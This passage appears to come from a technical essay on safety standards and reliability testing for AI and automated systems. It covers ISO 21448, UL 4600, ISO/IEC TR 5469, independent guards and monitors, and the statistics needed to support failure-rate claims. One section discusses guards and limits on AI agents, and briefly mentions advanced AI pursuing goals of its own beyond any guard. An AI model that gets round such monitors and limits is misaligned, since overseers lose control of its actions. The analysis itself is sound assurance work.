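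Assuming 100 catastrophic conditions may even leave a little room for failures nobody has listed. If analysts find only 60 in a particular aircraft, 40 shares of the allowance remain unused, though the unlisted conditions will not necessarily fit within them. For software, aviation grades how rigorously developers work instead of requiring a measured failure rate.

A committee writing a similar limit for AI would struggle with the first step, because a new kind of AI product lacks aviation's long record of accidents with known causes.

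### Harm without a broken part

A car's automatic emergency brake may slam on because the radar has mistaken an overhead sign for a stationary lorry, even though no part has failed and the software is running as written. ISO 26262 deals with faults, so the car industry wrote a second standard, ISO 21448, for the "safety of the intended functionality". According to Simkin (2021), it covers cases where the specification was inadequate or the sensors and software weren't good enough for the job. It also covers foreseeable misuse. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) connects the standard directly with rare and unfamiliar inputs.

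ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Overhead signs start in area 3. They move to area 2 when a car brakes hard under one during a test drive. Engineers then look for the triggering condition, such as a metal sign just beyond the crest of a hill, and change the sensor, adjust the software or restrict where the function may operate. If the fix works, the signs move to area 1.

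Testing shrinks area 3 by exposing the unknown hazards in it. Manufacturers drive long distances on public roads, run randomised simulations, deliberately combine difficult conditions and collect data from cars already sold. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, observe that physical tests can uncover "unknown unknowns" but are limited by cost and time, while simulation can probe many more cases. A simulator can produce surprising combinations, but only of things its programmers put in, so it can't produce a kind of road debris that none of them thought of.

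Nobody can count the scenarios left in area 3, so the manufacturer judges whether the area is small enough by setting an acceptance criterion. For instance, the hazardous behaviour must cause harm no more often than comparable human driving does. The manufacturer then converts the criterion into a validation target, such as a number of hours of representative driving without the behaviour. The accepted evidence combines results that meet such targets, analyses of the design, and an argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. After release, the manufacturer keeps watching for scenarios it missed.

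This works because the risk depends on how often cars will meet unknown scenarios, regardless of how many there are. Ten unknown hazards that each turn up once a century are less urgent than one that turns up every winter. Testers can estimate this frequency without describing the unknown scenarios, using a rule of thumb from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a fleet has driven 10,000 hours and met 12 kinds of hazardous scenario, 5 of them exactly once, then new kinds are probably still turning up at a rate of about 5 per 10,000 hours.

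Estimating risk from test hours assumes that future driving will resemble the test driving and that the car will stay the same. The second assumption is a problem because engineers look for hazards in order to change the car. A software update that fixes a problem with overhead signs might create a new one with bridges, and engineers then have to argue about how many of the old test hours still count.

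### Arguments, prompts and alarms for assumptions

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, chiefly vehicles with no human driver. It was first published in 2020, and its third edition came out in 2023. The developer must write an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use, and an independent assessor checks it. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe any technology.

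Much of the standard consists of long lists of prompts about things that developers have overlooked or might overlook. A team may have studied pedestrians carefully without asking what happens when a passenger opens a door in moving traffic, something the driver used to prevent. For many of the prompts, a developer can answer that the item doesn't apply but has to give a reason. The lists are an easy way to pool the industry's experience. A company can learn from them about hazards it had missed, but only those that someone has already thought of.

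The standard also uses safety performance indicators, which can detect a wider range of problems. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim in the assurance case, with a threshold. For example, the case might claim that the car almost always detects a cyclist at least 40 metres away. The developer counts how often the car first detects a cyclist at a shorter distance. If the count exceeds the threshold, the claim is false and the argument that depends on it needs revising, even if nobody has been hurt. The indicator works even if nobody has listed the cause, which could be a new style of reflective clothing or a bad batch of lenses.

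However, an indicator can monitor only an assumption that someone has written down. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge probably didn't realize they were assuming that wind pushes steadily, so they would hardly have set up an indicator to check it.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classes AI

None of these documents covers whether a neural network may be used inside a safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, addresses this by classifying AI in two ways, one of which is a technology class based on how well engineers can assure the AI. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough. In Class II, they are only partly enough, but engineers can identify additional methods to fill the gaps. In Class III, no known set of methods gives enough assurance. ISO/IEC explains that one product can contain several classes, since the code libraries under a neural network may be Class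 I while the trained network is more likely Class II or III.

Usage levels concern what the AI does:

- **A1 and A2:** the AI runs inside the safety system, with (A1) or without (A2) the possibility of making its decisions automatically.
- **B1 and B2:** engineers use the AI only while developing the safety system, with the same split.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act.
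- **D:** the AI is outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional methods | No adequate methods known |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The bottom row is the most useful part of the scheme. If nobody knows how to assure a technology, a company can still use it at level D, where safety depends entirely on the separation. Systems that keep learning in use can also be used only at that level.

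Designers may be tempted to claim level D too readily. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand their situation. The designers class it as level D because a separate, conventional emergency shutdown performs the safety function. Operators who act on the predictions will presumably change how often the shutdown has to act, even though it looks independent, and ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI that has this effect. If the network is Class III, the scheme offers a way to use it at level D but not at level C.

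#### The successor and related work

TR 5469 is only a Technical Report, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be a Technical Specification with requirements. In May 2024 it was a single project (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*). It now has three parts, on requirements, guidance and examples of application. According to BSI, a joint group from the AI and functional-safety committees is writing the series. The requirements cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. DIN adds that engineers are to use them with existing functional-safety standards, so they won't replace the SILs. The third part's latest recorded stage is a committee draft, on which voting closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and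 AI systems — Part 3*).

Standards for road vehicles are further ahead, with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers use it together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They derive safety requirements for the AI from several sources, including weaknesses found in operation and the definition of the AI's inputs, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). ISO/PAS 8800 also has clauses on assurance arguments, on the role of numerical targets alongside qualitative arguments, and on re-evaluating the assurance argument periodically while the vehicles are in use. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a provisional document that ISO must replace with a more permanent one or withdraw after six years at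 most.

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard for aircraft products that contain AI. Egawa and Mariani listed it in 2022 as AS6983, and it was later designated ED-324/ARP6983. It was still a draft in 2025, and its status since then is unclear.

### Limiting the consequences with a simpler safeguard

*AI at work* (2021) points out that a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI offered little guidance for safety-critical machines beyond referring readers to classic safety functions such as light barriers. This was good advice, because a light barrier stops a robot arm when a person breaks the beam, whether the arm was moving because of a worn gear, a programming mistake or a neural network that misidentified a worker's sleeve as a parcel.

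Safety engineering's main answer to unlisted failures is to put a simple, independent device between the complicated system and the harm, and to build that device well enough that people can trust it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such devices guards. In their view, high assurance requires near-complete understanding of a critical component, which they consider infeasible for machine learning, so the assurance should come from the guard, and the guard's design should rely on as few assumptions about the AI as possible.

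TR 5469 describes three designs, and Egawa and Mariani explain when each applies. Where possible, engineers provide a conventional back-up and a detector that switches to it when something looks wrong. The back-up can simply be to do nothing. Alternatively, a supervisor restricts the AI to actions already known to be safe. If neither is available, engineers run several different AI systems and combine their outputs by voting.

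Voting is the weakest of these designs because it relies on the systems failing at different times. If two systems each fail independently once in 10,000 cases, both fail together once in 100 million. But if the second also fails in 1% of the cases where the first fails, because those cases are hard to interpret, both fail together once in a million, which is a hundred times as often. Using different teams, training data and sensors helps. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but see no feasible way to validate that the failures are independent.

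They prefer to use diversity as one layer of several, an arrangement called defence in depth. Nuclear power stations have a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to meet the very strict safety target. The limitation system reduces the number of disruptive, expensive shutdowns. By analogy, a self-driving car could have one AI to drive it, a second and different AI to keep it out of dangerous situations, and a conventional emergency brake for the last second before a collision.

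### What a safeguard needs in order to work

A guard needs a way to detect an unsafe state and a safe state to fall back to. Both are available for an AI-controlled drone that must stay inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and conventional guidance can override the AI and turn the drone back, both without information about the AI's goal.

For a self-driving car the first condition is much harder to meet. A guard that checks whether a manoeuvre is safe needs the locations of pedestrians, which so far only machine learning can provide in any detail. If the guard uses the same picture of the road as the driving AI, it will miss any pedestrian missing from that picture, just as the AI does. A simple radar-triggered brake avoids this problem but covers fewer situations. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association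 in which current emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

They also mention dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews. No collision guard would have prevented these obstructions, however well it worked. A guard can save engineers from listing every *cause* of a harm, since the light barrier stops the arm whatever set it moving. They still have to list the *harms*, or at least the states that lead to them, because someone has to decide what the guard should detect.

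ISO/IEC notes that in a system with momentum, the monitor has to act while the system can still reach a safe state without crossing a limit. A monitor that reacts 50 metres from an obstacle is little help to a lorry that needs 60 metres to stop. Wide safety margins solve this, but if they make the limits too tight, the AI's output just follows the limiter and the AI serves no purpose. False alarms are also a problem, since a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag will annoy its passengers and risk a collision from behind.

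Changing what a system has to do is sometimes easier than building a guard for it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track instead of in traffic, so that it no longer needs sophisticated AI to perceive other road users. They also propose splitting the operating domain into small pieces, each with its own guard. The guard for dense traffic might use radar and emergency braking, while the one for motorways might use longer-range cameras and speed control. A separate detector would have to recognise which piece the car is in, and would itself need high assurance.

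Human supervision is the most popular safeguard, but Kroll and Berzins point to a large literature in which supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective. They lose track of which mode the machine is in, come to depend on the machine, tire of its alarms, and lose skills through lack of practice. Human intervention can also make things worse. ISO/IEC gives the example of a driver who hasn't noticed black ice and takes over because the car seems to be going too slowly.

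The time limit on reading unflagged X-rays, suggested in the first section, meets both conditions, and a simple timer can enforce it. It is easy to detect that an X-ray has gone unread for four hours, and having a radiologist read it immediately is a reasonable fallback if one is on duty.

### Guards for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose assistant often meets neither condition. If someone asks a chatbot about mixing two medicines, a guard would need to know a good deal of pharmacology, and something about the patient, to recognise a dangerous answer. The usual fallback is to refuse, but refusing isn't safe if the person has already taken both medicines and wants to know whether to call an ambulance.

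Bloomfield and Rushby think guards can be useful even here. Conventional methods can check some outputs, however the AI produced them. For example, if a language model translates requirements into a formal notation, a verification tool can analyse the result and send errors back for another attempt, although it can't confirm that the formal version means what the customer wanted. Many uses also pose no immediate threat to life, so a moderately reliable guard may be good enough. They therefore recommend that the makers of general models provide connection points where companies building particular applications can attach their own guards. The company that makes a pharmacy assistant, unlike the maker of the underlying model, knows which hazards matter.

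They are much less hopeful about a guard for the general model itself. Its hazards depend on what people use it for, so the guard can only apply broad principles such as honesty or avoiding harm, and applying a principle requires knowing the situation. Their example is a request to rewrite some text, which could come from someone writing in a second language or from someone hiding plagiarism. They conclude that such general constraints can provide neither automated protection nor assurance. A general model should also have more assurance than any single application because it will face more varied requests, but it is harder to assure.

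Their case rests partly on the view that language models have no model of the world and work by statistical association, and so should be expected to fail often. That view is less convincing now, and even in 2024 they allowed that implicit models might emerge in training. The plagiarism example doesn't depend on it, because a guard that sees only the text and the request can't tell the two users apart, however intelligent it is and whether it is human or artificial.

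They consider guarding infeasible for AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. They worry less that such a system will malfunction than that it will do what it was meant to do, or pursue goals of its own, with consequences nobody anticipated. A guard compares behaviour with a stated limit, and nobody knows which limit to state for these systems. They turn instead to research on aligning the systems' goals with those of people, but a conformity assessor could not check such alignment today.

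Their pessimism seems right about an assistant's statements but too broad for its actions. Many assistants now act as agents that send emails, run code and spend money, and some of those actions pass through ordinary software that can enforce a limit. A payment system can block any transfer above €200, whatever the agent's reason for making it. A file system can keep deleted files for 30 days. In both cases the unsafe state is easy to detect and there is a tolerable fallback, so a standard could require such limits and an inspector could verify them. The payment system would still allow a hundred transfers of €199 unless someone had thought to cap the total.

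## How much testing a numerical limit on failures needs

An inspector can check a cap on payments by trying to exceed it a few times. Checking a limit on how often a system fails takes far more work, because the inspector has to run the system on many cases and count the failures. A short calculation gives the number of cases needed.

### The rule of three

Suppose the X-ray system misses a fraction p of urgent scans. It catches any one urgent scan with probability 1 − p, and it catches n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, if the scans are independent of one another. An assessor who has seen n urgent scans without a miss can ask how large p could be before such a clean run became a 1-in-20 fluke:

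(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. To show that the system misses at most 1 in 1,000 urgent scans, the assessor needs 2,995 urgent scans without a miss, based on the exact equation with p = 0.001. If 2% of scans are urgent, as in the earlier accuracy example, the hospital has to go through about 150,000 chest X-rays to find that many.

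A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, because the limit is now the value of p at which the chance of one miss or none is 1 in 20. Supporting the same claim then takes about 4,740 urgent scans. With two misses, the limit is about 6.3/n.

| Limit on the failure rate | Cases needed, no failures, 95% confidence | One failure, 95% | No failures, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 460 |
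| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 4.6 million |

A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If the company can keep repeating the test with fresh scans, the system has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A standard that uses this rule therefore has to make companies report every attempt.

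The test can also fail good systems. A system that misses 1 urgent scan in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 scans without a miss. A test that allows a few misses is more likely to pass such a system but needs more scans.

These figures assume that the scans are independent. If the 2,995 scans came from 300 patients with about ten each, and the system tended to get all of one patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the evidence would be closer to that from 300 independent scans, which supports a limit of only 1 in 100. Similarly, asking a chatbot the same question 3,000 times gives a good estimate of how often it fails on that question but very little evidence about how often it fails on others.

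The scans also have to come from the same mix of cases the system will handle in use (see the next section), and the system has to stay the same. Somebody also has to recognise the failures. If the radiologists checking the results notice only 80% of the misses, n scans with no recorded misses support a limit of about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. The correction is small here, but it grows quickly for failures that are harder to notice, such as a plausible but wrong answer to a legal question.

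### Why one failure per billion hours is out of reach

For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours rather than cases. Regulators derived aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from accident history. Showing that a system meets this limit would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years for a single unit.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system that just met the target:

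| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these figures understate the testing needed, because a test that stops at the first failure gives a poor estimate of the true rate. Testers would have to wait for three failures to limit the chance of rejecting a good system to 5% and the chance of accepting one ten times worse to 1 or 2%. With 10,000 copies, that would take about 342 years.

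Butler and Finelli then looked at two ways of estimating a failure rate with less testing. With a reliability growth model, engineers fix each fault as it shows up, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one program from an earlier experiment, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous level. At that pace, the engineers would need to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The fastest-improving of the six programs in the experiment would still need 45,000 years. These figures also assume that the trend continues smoothly at failure rates too low to observe.

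The slowdown occurs because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the later ones are harder to find and less worth fixing. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives an example from a command and control system. The testing time needed to reach an average of 289 seconds between failures was about 22 times that average. For an average of 1,054 seconds, it was about 70 times the average.

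The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. As with the AI systems in the previous section, this relies on the versions failing independently. If three versions run once per second and each fails once in a million executions, independence would imply about one system failure per 100 million hours, even though nobody has tested for failure rates below one in a million. Without independence, the system's failure rate could be anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100 per hour.

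Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Other researchers found the same.

Testing directly whether versions fail independently can take too long to be practical. Suppose each version fails once per 100,000 hours, and two fail together once per 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than if they were independent. Engineers could run the system for 100 years and would most likely never see a joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that one must either settle for targets that testing can reach or give up on proving by experiment that a system meets its target, though they liked neither option.

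This limits what anyone can *show* before release. Littlewood points out that some systems, including recent airliners, later proved extremely reliable in service.

Systems that can be tested much faster than they are used are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with only one input a month would take just 16 days to test, if each test took a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs per second. An image classifier is closer to the exception, since a computer can run it on 150,000 stored X-rays in an afternoon, although finding out what the X-rays really showed takes longer.

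### How far driverless cars would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study by the American research institute RAND, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

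Showing that the cars are *better* than human drivers takes much longer. If they were 20% safer, a test with an 80% chance of confirming this would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. To tell the two rates apart, the test would have to run until the cars had killed about 99 people, compared with about 124 for human drivers over the same distance.

The 12.5 years of testing needed for deaths falls to two months for reported injuries and one month for reported crashes, because both are more common than deaths. But crash rates may not be a reliable guide to death rates, because automated cars may have a different mix of crashes from human-driven ones. A fleet that avoids scraping bumpers but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at night could have a low crash rate and still have a high death rate.

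A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why Kalra and Paddock assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, would take 14 years to cover 8.8 billion miles, the distance needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. A larger fleet does shorten the test, but a fleet that size consists mostly of cars already on sale, so the public would be taking the risk while the evidence was being collected. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules designed to change as evidence accumulates.

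### What prior evidence can add

Before engineers test a car or a reactor, they have already reviewed the design, run simulations and seen similar products in use. Bayesian statistics offers a way to take this knowledge into account. The assessor starts with a prior, meaning a degree of belief in each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results.

Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 how little this adds in demanding cases. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failure and the assessor started with no particular view of its failure rate, the chance that it survives another t hours is

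t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. One simple way to include a prior belief is to add b imaginary failure-free hours to the t₀ hours observed in the test. To claim an even chance of surviving a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the assessor needs b = 999,000, so nearly all of the confidence must come from what the assessor believed before the test.

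Evidence that the developers followed good practice can hardly provide enough confidence that a program meets a numerical limit on failures. Littlewood found surprisingly little data on how reliable the software from any particular development process was. Even good data would give only an average for the process, and the program being assessed might be worse.

#### Assuming the worst about what the assessor doesn't know

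An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over all possible failure rates. When the data contain few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor made up. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by having the assessor state only the beliefs they can defend, then using the least favourable prior that fits them.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. Their assessor has confidence θ that the death rate per mile is no higher than ε, an engineering goal set a hundred times below the human rate. After n miles without a death, the guaranteed confidence that the rate is below a laxer limit p is

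θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The second term in the denominator is the pessimistic part because it treats a car that misses its goal as having a death rate just above p, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

With p set at the human rate, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the goal is met needs 69 million miles of testing to reach 95% confidence, compared with 275 million in the RAND study. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The totals differ because 95% confidence corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, which is roughly double the first assessor's starting odds of 9 to 1 but 171 times the second's starting odds of 1 to 9.

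Zhao and colleagues suggest that a separate safety subsystem could justify 90% confidence, before a car has driven on a public road, that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The subsystem would be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means, much like the guards in the previous section. That is reasonable, though 90% still seems high. A standard that adopted the method would have to specify what evidence justifies which θ, because the amount of testing these two assessors require differs by a factor of seven.

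After one death, the conservative method also requires many more miles than the 4.7/n rule. To claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, it requires 3.88 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, while the 4.7/n rule requires 1.15 billion. Under the least favourable prior in this case, a car that met its goal would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the car has not met it.

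#### Ways for a cautious calculation to go wrong

Calculations meant to be cautious can still be too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for one question isn't the worst case for another. An assessor who wants to know the chance that a system will run without failure therefore needs a separate result, like those in Salako (2025), *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

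Poor records can cause the same problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether a car's planned manoeuvre is safe. Its log may show that the monitor was wrong twice, but not whether it braked unnecessarily or failed to brake. In one example, an analysis that ignored this difference gave steadily rising confidence as clean runs accumulated, while one that accounted for it gave no confidence, however long the clean run. They propose calculating the result for every possible split between the two kinds of error and using the lowest.

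The other weak point is the assumption that test results are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Muhammad calculated that if the assessor admits some doubt about independence, confidence in the system first rises as failure-free tests accumulate, then falls and eventually approaches zero. A very long series without failures may just mean that conditions happened to stay easy, as with a car driven all summer and never on ice.

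### The dispute over the annex to IEC 61508

IEC 61508 prescribes techniques for software instead of requiring a measured failure rate, but Annex D of Part 7 gives guidelines for judging existing software by its operating record. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call the annex sparse and sometimes misleading, and set out to write a replacement.

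They were responding to developers who want to calculate a safety integrity level (SIL) directly from their numbers. In their example, a client has logged around 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. For continuous functions, SIL 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. By the rule of three, 30 million failure-free hours would be enough, so the client seems to have more than it needs.

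Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim. An operating system stores information that affects how it handles later inputs, so a single trial runs from start-up to shutdown and includes every input in between, with its timing. Such sequences hardly ever repeat. Ladkin and Littlewood also insist that the future mix of inputs must be identical to the recorded one, not just similar. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. If that combination is absent from the log but occurs in the new plant, the software will fail there despite its perfect record.

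They also require that somebody detected every past failure, and that no hidden factor in the surroundings affected the results. In one assessment, developers told the assessors that their software didn't depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

Taken literally, the demand for identical inputs would rule out almost every use of operating records. How much a mismatch matters depends on how low the claimed failure rate is. If software handles each input separately and the new mix differs from the old in one input per 10,000, its failure rate can change by at most one in 10,000. That change would invalidate a claim of one in a million but hardly affect a claim of one in 100. Ladkin and Littlewood's strict requirement is therefore right for SIL 3 but excessive for many AI products.

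The X-ray classifier meets their condition about memory because it treats each scan afresh. A chatbot that forgets everything between conversations roughly meets it if testers count each whole conversation as one trial. An assistant that remembers its user from month to month does not, because an early conversation can affect all the later ones.

Ladkin and Littlewood accept the use of statistics. They hold that software inherits a reliability requirement from the safety function it serves, and that developers should routinely demonstrate that the software meets it. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had done so.

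### Where a modest rate is enough

A modest limit on failures can be tested directly, as it was for the computer system that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence at the time of licensing supported only 1 in 1,000, and a review of the whole plant's safety found that this was sufficient. Testers later ran the system on the scale needed to support 1 in 10,000, which takes about 46,000 demands without a failure for 99% confidence.

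Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that not assigning software a failure probability also has drawbacks. Suppose an accident happens if a program and its mechanical back-up both fail, or if a third part fails by itself. The back-up fails 1 time in 100 and the third part 1 time in 100,000. If analysts treat the program as practically perfect, they will spend their budget on the third part. If they can justify only a failure probability of 1 in 100 for the program, the program and back-up fail together 1 time in 10,000, and analysts should spend on that pair first.

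Ashmore's team tested a control algorithm that was already in use, running 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that rate, a 32-core machine could run the 4.6 million tests needed to support a claimed limit of one failure in a million in under eight minutes. Most of the time was spent checking the answers against a formal specification. The algorithm alone could run about a million cases per second per core.

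AI differs most from Ashmore's example in how results are checked, because nobody has a formal specification of a collapsed lung. Each test case needs a radiologist's reading or a later diagnosis, so testing on 3,000 urgent cases is a major project and testing on 3 million is almost impossible. A company willing to pay for labels can therefore show a limit of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 for a narrow task, but not much better.

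Ashmore doubted that standards would ever require such figures, because the methods don't suit all software. That is a good reason not to require them everywhere, but a standard could still require them for products like image classifiers, where the cases are separate and the right answers eventually become known.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

The rule of three counts failures without regard to their cause, so it covers new kinds as well as familiar ones. But a 1-in-1,000 limit reveals nothing about how many of the failures still to come will be surprises. The rule of thumb for road testing from the previous section, known as the Good–Turing estimate, helps here:

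chance that the next use shows a new kind of failure ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of uses)

The share of recorded uses that showed a kind of failure seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next use will show a new kind. This works because each recorded use was equally likely to have come last, and the last use would have shown a new kind of failure only if that kind appeared nowhere else in the record.

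Suppose the X-ray system has processed 10,000 scans and the hospital has sorted its failures by cause. Some causes, such as badly positioned patients, account for dozens of failures, while eight others have each appeared once. The chance that the next scan fails from a new cause is then about 8/10,000, or 0.08%. Over the next 10,000 scans, the hospital should expect about eight new causes, or somewhat fewer because fewer remain undiscovered as each one is found. Eight is a small count, so the true chance could easily be 50% lower or higher.

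The estimate's biggest omission is severity. All eight kinds of failure could be harmless, such as a false alarm caused by a necklace, while the ninth could be a fault that hides every collapsed lung for a weekend. The estimate gives every kind the same weight, so a standard could use it to decide when testing has stopped finding new kinds of failure, but not whether the remaining ones are tolerable.

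The estimate also depends on how people sort the failures. If an engineer files all eight oddities under "unusual anatomy", no kind has appeared exactly once and the estimate drops to zero. A company that wants a low figure could do this without falsifying any data. A standard would need to fix the categories in advance or have someone independent do the sorting. Even then, the estimate would leave out failures that nobody recognised.

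Rare kinds of failure can still be frequent in total. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the software faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years of running. A single customer can ignore such a fault, but with 10,000 copies in use it appears about twice a year, and there may be hundreds like it. The same would apply to an AI model with millions of users, whose rarest failures may never appear in laboratory tests but happen somewhere every day.

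### What an update does to the evidence

Engineers who update a system have to decide how much of the old test evidence still counts. Littlewood advises treating software as new after a fix and counting only the failure-free running since then, because there is no upper limit on how much less reliable a bad fix can make it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly requires test evidence to come from the same version of the software, and every version to have some road testing of its own.

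Discarding all the earlier test evidence seems wasteful when the change is small, and Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of it an assessor can keep. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough in their earlier example to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, but about 19 million more miles if the assessor is only 99% sure.

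At 80% confidence, the new version needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. This is because the assessor started out 90% confident that the old version was a hundred times safer than people, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse than its predecessor.

For a trained system, 99% is hard to justify. Engineers can often show that a change to conventional software affects only one function. But retraining a neural network can change all of its internal numbers at once, so an X-ray system retrained to handle a new scanner may have become slightly worse at reading scans of elderly patients. A provider that retrains every month also never has more than a month of experience with the current version.

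Stored test cases make retesting much easier. The X-ray company can run the new version on the same 150,000 scans overnight, and radiologists only need to review the scans on which the two versions' outputs differ, because the earlier verdicts still apply to the rest. But if developers start choosing updates by how well they do on those scans, the scans will no longer be a fair sample, and a standard would have to require new ones that the developers have never seen. Recorded drives are harder to reuse, because other drivers would have reacted differently to a car that braked earlier or later.

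## Guarantees that hold only under stated assumptions

Counting failures can support a limit of about 1 in 1,000 for a narrow task, but much stricter limits soon become impractical to test this way. Three other methods seem to support stronger claims. Formal verification can prove that no input in a described region breaks a rule. Conformal prediction attaches a guaranteed success rate to a system's answers, and statistical certification estimates very rare failures from a fairly small sample. A standard could cite any of them, but each relies on assumptions that a buyer who sees only the certificate may not know about.

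### Proving that no input breaks a rule

The formal-methods part of ISO's robustness series, ISO/IEC 24029-2, sets out a three-step procedure. An engineer describes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement mathematically, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. ISO's example is whether a network that labels a photograph "car" would change the label if the value of any one pixel changed, which has a definite answer for a given network and photograph.

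A local property covers one test input and small variations of it, such as a car photograph and every version of it rotated by up to 5 degrees. Proving the property for that photograph doesn't prove it for any other. A global property covers all possible inputs, but someone has to define which inputs are possible. Engineers can do this for aircraft, where the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. It is much harder for images, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself.

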